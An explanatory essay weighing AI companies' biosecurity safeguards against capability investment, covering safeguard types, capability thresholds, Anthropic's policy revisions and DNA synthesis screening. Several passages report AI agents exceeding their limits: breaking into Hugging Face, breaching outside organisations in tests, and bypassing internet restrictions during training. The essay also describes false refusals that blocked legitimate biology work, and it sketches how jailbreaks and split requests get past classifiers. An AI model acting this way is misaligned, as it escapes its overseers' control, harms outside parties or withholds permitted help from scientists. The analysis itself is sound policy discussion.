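# Should AI companies put biosecurity safeguards ahead of capability investment?

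## What the safeguards are and what a company has to choose between

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn biology from their training text, along with law, history and programming. Scientists use them to search the literature, plan experiments and analyse genetic data. Some of that knowledge would also help someone make a biological weapon, so the companies that build the models add safeguards, meaning any measure that makes a model less useful for causing biological harm. A company must divide its limited money, computing power and staff between safeguards and capability investment, which is spending on computing power, data and research to make models more capable.

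AI could raise biological risk in two ways. First, it could enable more people to cause harm. Producing a dangerous pathogen has so far taken training and laboratory experience that few people have, but a model that explains methods and helps with failed experiments could enlarge that group. Second, it could help people who already have the skill design a pathogen more dangerous than any they could otherwise obtain. There is dispute over how much uplift today's models give in either case, meaning how much better people do with a model than with the next best resource, usually the internet. Safeguards against novices mostly have to withhold explanations that specialists already know, while safeguards against specialists have to withhold help at the edge of research, where legitimate scientists most want it.

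### Where each safeguard acts

A developer can add safeguards at several points, from choosing the training text to answering a customer. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, covers changes to the model, measures in the system around it, and measures outside the company.

The earliest safeguard is data filtering, in which the developer leaves dangerous material out of the model's training text. But facts about pathogens are also useful in vaccine research, and a capable model may use harmless material to work out some of what was left out. Unlearning comes after the initial training. The developer alters the model to remove particular knowledge, such as detailed virology, but a modest amount of further training can often restore it.

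Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Developers show it examples of these requests paired with refusals and reward it for refusing. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, so a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak, can sometimes extract it.

Once customers are using the model, separate models or detectors called classifiers screen requests and answers and block or flag dangerous ones. They can catch what refusal training misses, but a patient user may get past them by splitting a dangerous request into innocent-looking pieces, and they may block a harmless question, which is a false refusal. Access tiers make the permitted use depend on who the user is and how the company has checked them, so a verified virologist can get answers that the general public cannot. These checks put off some legitimate users, and someone with stolen credentials can get around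 them.

Defensive applications work outside the model's own deployment, using AI to detect, prevent or treat disease outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum has a related category for help that AI developers give to other defenders, such as synthetic DNA makers that screen orders and customers. Help of this kind is still useful when an attacker uses another company's model, whereas classifiers and access tiers are not. Those safeguards also fail for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters, change them and run the model without the developer's oversight.

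When the Forum published its catalogue in July 2025, only refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers appeared in every member company's safety policy. The catalogue listed identity checks on users as experimental. By November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were running programmes that gave approved life-science organisations access to a less restricted model.

### Capability thresholds and where the leading models stand

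Companies apply their strongest safeguards only to some models. To decide which, they set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards will apply, and test each new model against them. Twelve companies published such policies after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Companies therefore have to use judgement when they classify their own models, and outsiders can only partly check the result.

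Anthropic made its best-known threshold decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which includes refusal training and defences against opportunistic theft of the model. ASL-3 adds real-time classifiers and more than 100 security controls against more sophisticated thieves. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but its policy calls for the higher level whenever the company cannot show that a model falls well short of the threshold. It also wanted to test and refine the protections before they became necessary. ASL-3 is narrowly aimed at extended help with making a weapon and at universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a field. It is not meant to hide individual facts that anyone can look up.

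Anthropic has since defined two levels, CB-1 and CB-2, that correspond closely to the two routes of risk. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. In November it reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. In his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knows what result would have reversed it.

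The higher threshold has also changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to develop novel weapons, and it now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give such people significant uplift while still falling below the new threshold, so they might have crossed the old one. There can be good reasons to sharpen a vague threshold, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the change. Even so, a model rated below CB-2 can now give more help with novel weapons than a model below the novel-weapons threshold could a year earlier.

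OpenAI's corresponding level, "High", applies to a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. There is one level above it, "Critical". OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a web browser, as High in July 2025, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. It did the same with GPT-5 soon afterwards, saying that this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model met the definition.

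By late 2026 the classification no longer rested on precaution alone. On 30 October OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved life-science organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that the model passed the company's indicative marks for High on three of four tests. For this result, OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, because safety training might hide what the model knows. These tests measure particular skills and do not show that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates both new models High in biology and chemistry and Critical only in cybersecurity, according to the passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

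Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", with a lower alert threshold that warns before a model reaches them. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind applied precautionary safeguards to both models. The survey dates from mid-2026 and does not cover Gemini 4.

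The labels are not exactly equivalent, because each company writes its own definitions and runs its own tests. But Anthropic and OpenAI both treat their leading models as possibly useful to a novice, and as of December 2026 neither has placed a released model at its higher biological level.

### What a company gives up

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026). These totals overstate capability investment, because data centres and chips also serve ordinary cloud customers, but they show the scale on which the largest companies are building. No AI company publishes a comparable total for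 biosecurity, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of its resources any of them devotes to it.

They can see what kinds of things a company gives up, one of which is computing power. Classifiers that read every exchange use capacity that could serve customers or train the next model, although in 2025 Anthropic described the extra load as moderate.

Staff time is harder to get, because much of the work needs people who know both biology and its dangers. For example, Marshall and colleagues, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, built BioTIER to test whether models refuse the right things. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. A company also needs people to build the classifiers and investigate the accounts they flag.

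Safety work can also delay a model's release. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next generation of models in January 2027 instead of November. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported a delay of at least six weeks and the transfer of dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic will also wait at least two weeks after finishing a model before using it to help train the next, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*. The episode shows a leading company giving up development time and staff for safety work during a commercial race. It doesn't show how much time or staff biosecurity alone would require, because Anthropic's reasons were general (protecting the models from theft and raising standards for their behaviour).

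Safeguards also make a model less useful, which affects customers first. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, which is widely available and blocks most biology research tasks, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and goes to vetted users. In August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false refusals, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Biology blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If so, many of the earlier blocks did not improve safety, and how much usefulness a safeguard takes away depends heavily on how precisely the company targets it. But the claim is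 Anthropic's own, and we can't tell from the number of blocks how many of the requests now answered are dangerous.

OpenAI's figures allow a more direct comparison, because GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same parameters as the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra, but differs in what it will answer and who may use it. Infobae reports that on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and answered 63.3% correctly, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly. The gap roughly measures how much help stricter safeguards withhold from scientists working near dangerous topics, though part of it is also the protection OpenAI intended.

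### Three decisions that are easy to run together

"Putting safeguards first" can mean spending more on them, choosing the right ones, or holding back a model until they work. A company can do any of these without the others.

How much a company should spend on biosecurity safeguards depends on how much risk its models add and on what else it could do with the money, including work on other dangers. Capability thresholds give little guidance on the amount, since they set when stronger protection must be in place but not what it should cost.

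Which safeguards to fund first depends on how much risk each one removes given everything else already in place. The Frontier Model Forum recommends layers that fail independently. By that reasoning, a second classifier that misses the same requests as the first adds almost nothing, however well it scores when tested alone, while a cheaper measure at another stage may add a good deal.

Thresholds are supposed to settle whether a company delays a model. In the risk-management framework that Stelling and colleagues use as their standard, a company commits to pausing development or deployment if it cannot bring its safeguards up to the required level. Most of the twelve policies describe steps this serious with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and they leave unclear who has the final say.

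Some faults appear only when a model is nearly ready, and earlier spending does not guarantee time to fix them. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, 22 days before its release on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early version, tested with its biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks on synthetic DNA orders. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused every time, so the classifiers were blocking requests that the model itself rarely refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all the requests even without the classifiers. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release.

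## Whether safeguards should come before capability or grow alongside it

OpenAI repaired the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra before the release date. If the repair had taken longer, the company would have had to delay the release or go ahead without the safeguard, and people who agree that biological safeguards are necessary disagree about which it should choose. Some think a company should not release a dangerous model, and perhaps should not train it further, until the safeguards exist. Others want companies to develop capability and safeguards together, strengthening the safeguards as fast as they can without pausing capability work whenever the safeguards fall behind.

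### The argument for making capability wait

The argument for putting safeguards first starts from expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. If, for illustration, a model without safeguards added one chance in 100,000 each year of an epidemic that kills ten million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would die. The company would probably see no attack whether or not it had safeguards, so the absence of attacks is poor evidence that it can do without them. OpenAI accepted this point in June 2025, when it said it was not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears 'High' Capability Threshold in Biology*.

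The company earns the revenue from a more capable model, but if the model helped cause an epidemic, most of the people killed would never have used it. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore release the model too early, even if it correctly estimates the probability of an epidemic.

A developer cannot get back copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded, or of a model that someone has stolen. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can add a classifier later, though it cannot undo help that users have already received from the model.

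Safeguards also take time to build. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works on safety policy at Anthropic, describes the work involved there. Engineers had to add classifiers to the systems that serve customers while keeping those systems fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to decide on customers' requests for exemptions, and partner companies that sell access to the models had to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without a formal policy pushing all these teams towards one goal.

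Delaying a model until safeguards are ready reduces risk, but it also withholds whatever good the model would do. For a model on the company's own servers, each month of delay avoids a month of unprotected risk and loses a month of benefits. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is larger than the benefit, regardless of how long the delay lasts.

The case for delaying release is stronger for a model with open weights, because the company cannot add a safeguard to the copies later. Suppose the model in the example would save 200 lives a year, and six months' work would produce a lasting safeguard that halves the risk. Waiting would lose the 100 lives the model would have saved and avoid 50 expected deaths, for a net loss of 50 lives. The safeguard would then prevent 50 expected deaths a year, making up for that loss after one year of use. If the same model ran only on the company's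 servers, waiting would not be justified unless theft was likely, because the company could add the safeguard after release.

### Commitments and budgets

An if-then commitment turns this argument into a rule that a company adopts in advance. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quote Karnofsky's earlier definition, which says that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. People can support such a rule without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Karnofsky hoped this would create a broad consensus and, eventually, regulation.

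*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a 2023 case in which H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would trigger a briefing. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found no unusual rise, and waited. The trigger prevented an overreaction and would have made a real outbreak hard to dismiss.

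Panjabi wants triggers of this kind for AI. One is evidence that someone without advanced training has used a model to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement. Another is an order to a DNA maker for a dangerous sequence that an AI model designed. He also wants independent testing before deployment, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and wider DNA synthesis screening. A company could accept all of these without delaying its investment in capability.

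The rule depends on knowing when the "if" has come true. Hospital data can show that a disease is spreading between people, but a model's usefulness to a weapon-maker is much harder to observe. Anthropic (2026) calls biology a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The precautionary rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 still works under this uncertainty, but ambiguous results make it much harder to persuade rivals or governments to do the same.

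In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Biosecurity would get only part of that share. A company that funds safety early is more likely to have safeguards ready in time. But the proposal would not by itself delay a model's release, since a company could spend the full third and still lack a working classifier. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as safety spending, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

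In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund make the more modest suggestion that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals.

### The argument for building both together

In June 2025, OpenAI accepted much of the case for waiting, but its plan, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), was to keep "layering in safeguards" as its models became more capable. It expected its coming models to be able to help people with little expertise create biological threats. It told Axios, in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), that it needed "near perfection", including people who could quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed.

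OpenAI's main reason for going ahead was medicine. It said that its models were already helping scientists identify which drugs were most likely to succeed in human trials, and might soon help design better vaccines. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, reports that the company acknowledged a model able to make such discoveries could also do harm. OpenAI again presented the benefits and the risk together in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026).

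These medical benefits should be weighed against the expected deaths, because people also die when a useful drug arrives a year late. But much of the benefit would come through professional scientists, and OpenAI and Anthropic already give approved organisations less restricted models. A company could withhold biological help from the public while still providing it to those scientists. The medical benefits are therefore a better argument against halting training, which would also delay the scientists' model, than against delaying a public release.

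Supporters of building both together also point to the burden safeguards place on companies. Anthropic says it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs". Karnofsky wants companies to get as much risk reduction as they can for each unit of "business pain". He thinks burdensome rules with small benefits take safety staff away from better work, encourage people to follow the wording of the rules instead of their purpose, and turn colleagues against safety in general. He isn't sure that Anthropic's work on biological jailbreaks was worth all the effort. But if a safeguard takes little effort and is nearly ready, waiting for it is a small burden. The argument is strongest where a safeguard would take years to build or nobody yet knows how to build it.

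A careful company that stops building more capable models may also lose influence. It may lose customers and researchers to less careful companies, and then be unable to study the most capable models or show rivals which safeguards are practical. Anthropic can point to some success in influencing others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies added comparable biological classifiers. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk.

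That record supports the claim that a leading company can influence others, although Anthropic built it while its policy still contained a promise to pause. But any company can make this argument about itself, and if every company believes the world is safer with it in front, none will wait. How much a company would lose by waiting depends on the length of the delay, and a few weeks are unlikely to remove a leading developer from the frontier.

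### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund note that this version allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

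Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if it stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down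 alone without regulation.

Anthropic's other reasons were that unclear test results had weakened its public case for action, that American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company could not build the safeguards the old policy implied for more capable models. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

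Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards would be ready. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds, including the one for biological and similar weapons, within two years. Under the old policy, announcing that they had done so would have required a pause, perhaps for years. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but the incentive he describes is a serious objection to if-then commitments in general. The more a company would lose by declaring that it has reached a threshold, the less outsiders can trust it to do so.

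Under the new policy, Anthropic still commits to maintaining protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against known biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. For novel weapons, it commits to applying protections at least that strong to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry as a whole do much more, probably including security against theft by state-level attackers, but does not commit to doing this alone.

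Anthropic's remaining promises to delay cover two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently identifies by their ability to automate AI research, so a model could cross the threshold for novel biological weapons without triggering either promise. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, a statement of intent that leaves the decision to Anthropic.

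Many critics objected less to the new policy than to the way Anthropic had described the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. He thinks that policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company to account for breaking a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with admitting the change before it had to act on it. He is more worried that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first, whereas the old exception applied when a rival had crossed first. He expects Anthropic to use competitors' behaviour as an excuse for almost any release, and has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if it ever makes a long and costly pause.

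Karnofsky replies that he never expected these policies to produce a large voluntary pause. He wanted them to push companies into building safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. The commenter aysja answers that many people understood the pause as the central safety feature, so removing it was not an ordinary revision. Another commenter argues that companies need not accept the political climate, because a leading developer could help change it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable.

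Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the regular risk reports the new policy requires. If Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. But the company still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress. They also think a report that describes a high risk and then defends deployment will attract much less attention than a pause would have. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that the change showed Anthropic moving its safety planning into "triage mode", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

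The critics have the stronger argument about trust. Anthropic let people treat its promise as binding, so anyone relying on its next promise has reason to discount it. Whether a pause by one company would reduce biological risk is a separate question that depends on how long the pause lasts, what the company does with the time, and whether an attacker could get similar help elsewhere.

### The pauses of 2026

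Leading companies did stop some of their work later that year, after cybersecurity incidents and failures to control AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and held back its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

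On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators working within AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Of these, he committed Anthropic only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

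Eight days later, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. The company paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

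None of these decisions was based on a finding about biology. The visible response to biological risk has been to change what a model will answer and who may use it. Panjabi reports that Anthropic banned the accounts involved in five cases of biological misuse it disclosed in 2026. A company could delay a model because of biological risk without announcing it, so the public record cannot show how often this happens.

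The pauses weaken the claim that a leading company cannot risk stopping. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after restarting its largest run. But the pauses lasted weeks, while Karnofsky was arguing against one that might last years. Most also came after a problem had occurred, and OpenAI had explained in 2025 why companies cannot wait for something to go wrong in biology before acting.

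Putting safeguards first is now a fairly modest demand for known weapons, since Anthropic has shown that a company can have classifiers running on the day it releases a model. The demand is harder to meet for novel weapons. If an Anthropic model crosses the novel-weapons threshold before anyone has built the security that Anthropic recommends, the company will have to choose between a long halt and releasing the model with weaker protection than it thinks the industry needs.

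## The case for spending the money elsewhere

Some people who take biological risk seriously think that safeguards on models get too much of the available money. They would rather spend it on controlling materials and laboratories, on other dangers from AI, or on preventing laboratory accidents. To justify moving the money, they have to show that it would prevent more harm elsewhere, and a bigger problem isn't always the one where it would. Suppose $10 million could remove a tenth of a danger that kills an average of 1,000 people a year, or a hundredth of one that kills 5,000. Spending it on the smaller danger would prevent 100 deaths a year instead of 50. They also have to explain why the money should come from safeguards rather than from capability investment.

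### Physical barriers to making a weapon

A model can explain a laboratory method, but its user still has to obtain materials, do the work by hand and release the result. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) described a chain that runs from a malicious intention and an idea, through biological data and a live organism, to testing and release. Information helps mainly near the start. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials for such work, and thought an entirely new pathogen would take a well-funded team with expertise in several technologies. On the evidence available in 2024, they judged biological harm from AI to be "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

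A company can reduce the risk of an attack by withholding information, even if most attackers would fail in the laboratory. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage. Suppose a model raises someone's chance of making a workable plan from 40% to 80%, and the chance of carrying out the plan is one in a thousand. The chance of a successful attack then rises from 0.04% to 0.08%. Blocking the model's help would halve the risk, and so would a physical control that halved the chance of success in the laboratory. A hard laboratory stage lowers the total risk, but we can't infer from that which stage is cheaper to make harder.

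The stages are not independent, which strengthens the physical-barrier argument. People who need a model to write their plan are probably also the most likely to fail at the lab work, so blocking the plan would prevent fewer attacks than multiplying the stages' probabilities suggests. Peppin and colleagues still wrote that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible, and they did not conclude that companies should drop their safeguards. They asked researchers to study the whole chain and pay more attention to models built specifically for biology.

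Evidence since 2024 has weakened this case but not overturned it. OpenAI said in 2025 that access to laboratories and materials was still a barrier but that "those barriers are not absolute". Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a laboratory trial that year in which models gave novices no statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* reports that SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Lack of practical skill was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back, and a more accurate model might help them more.

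Later models do perform better on biology tests. In April 2026, an early version of GPT-5.5 beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge, and OpenAI's next flagship model set new highs on several measures in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

Models can also do some of the work of taking a plan into the laboratory. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight models on designing DNA segments, operating a benchtop synthesiser (a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory) and writing protocols. Performance varied, but every model designed biologically coherent DNA in at least some attempts. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could take the first steps in using biological design tools, which might reduce the expertise needed to use them. Nobody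 in either study made a pathogen, so the physical barriers are still substantial. But it is no longer safe to assume that a general-purpose model supplies only information.

### Synthesis screening and the new US rules

Synthesis screening is the most popular choice among people who want to spend on physical barriers. Scientists routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Before making it, a careful supplier compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, the supplier investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes this process from inside a company that makes synthetic DNA. He wants the government to make screening compulsory, because a supplier that skips the checks can take orders away from one that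 does them.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the field's main strategy document, explains why DNA is an attractive place to intervene. Its authors and their research partners compared DNA with more than 200 other points in the chain, including ordinary laboratory equipment. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order for DNA reveals what the customer wants to make, whereas an order for pipettes reveals very little. The market is also small enough to regulate. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and some 70% of them are in the United States, China or the European Union.

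Screening can work without being universal, because an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order. In the IFP paper's model, going from 10% to 20% coverage achieves almost nothing, while protection improves quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60%. The paper sets a target of 80% and cites a British estimate that compulsory screening would return £3.50 in avoided harm for every £1 spent. It was written by staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to promote screening, so it is hardly neutral, but the threshold argument is plausible and counts against relying on voluntary screening.

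On 5 November 2026 the White House issued rules that require DNA screening in some cases. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes them. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

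ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department page, shows that the government had made screened purchases a condition of research grants before the new policy. But that framework let suppliers vouch for their own compliance. Under the new policy, NIST will test them, and a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

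Private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from whomever they like. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, includes other reservations from American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves an opening for a determined buyer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without synthesising its DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the policy real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to carry it out.

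The policy also does not directly bind suppliers abroad, though *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that they may adopt screening to keep their American customers. IFP reports that at least one German company bought better screening software for this reason.

AI is also making it harder for the software to recognize dangerous orders, because a sequence that a model has redesigned may keep a dangerous function without closely resembling anything on a list. Microsoft researchers demonstrated this weakness and found a way to address it (WBHM, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*), but every such fix has to keep up with the next model. Monrad and colleagues (2026), who have spent years promoting screening, concede that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own. In *Our work to secure the bioscience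 supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio the day after the new rules came out, they also say they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less robust.

Safeguards on models act earlier than DNA screening, before anyone places an order. They also protect screening, because the early GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help users evade it when its classifiers were absent. A company that cut its classifiers to pay for screening could therefore weaken that screening. Screening also helps where model safeguards are missing, since a DNA supplier may catch a buyer who got help from a model without any. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues for securing DNA synthesis in addition to models for this reason, and notes that only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025.

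Screening would also be cheap to expand without drawing on the safeguards budget. IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work on it full-time, and wants five times as many. If each extra person cost $300,000 a year, the 200 new staff would cost $60 million a year, less than 0.01% of the capital spending that the four largest technology companies planned for 2026. Closing the biggest gap, in the coverage of private buyers, depends more on a law than on money. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already signed an open letter asking Congress for one.

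To justify cutting AI safeguards, supporters of physical controls would have to show that screening will soon cover private buyers and foreign suppliers, that it can recognise AI-designed sequences, and that attackers have few good alternatives to synthetic DNA. None of that was true at the end of 2026. The evidence does support spending more on screening, and an AI company that already has a sound set of classifiers would probably prevent more harm by funding screening than by adding another similar classifier.

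### Stolen models and misaligned systems

Zach Stein-Perlman objects that companies face worse dangers than biological misuse of their services. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, written after the model releases of summer 2025, he calls misuse through a company's own service "relatively unimportant". He is more worried that someone will steal a model's weights, the parameters that make it work, and that future systems will be misaligned, meaning they will pursue goals their developers did not intend.

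He argues that a company's safeguards can only remove help that an attacker couldn't get from open-weight models, stolen copies or less careful rivals. He says companies largely know how to prevent misuse of their own services but have no comparable answer to state-backed thieves or misaligned systems. He also expects everyone to notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering their models widely.

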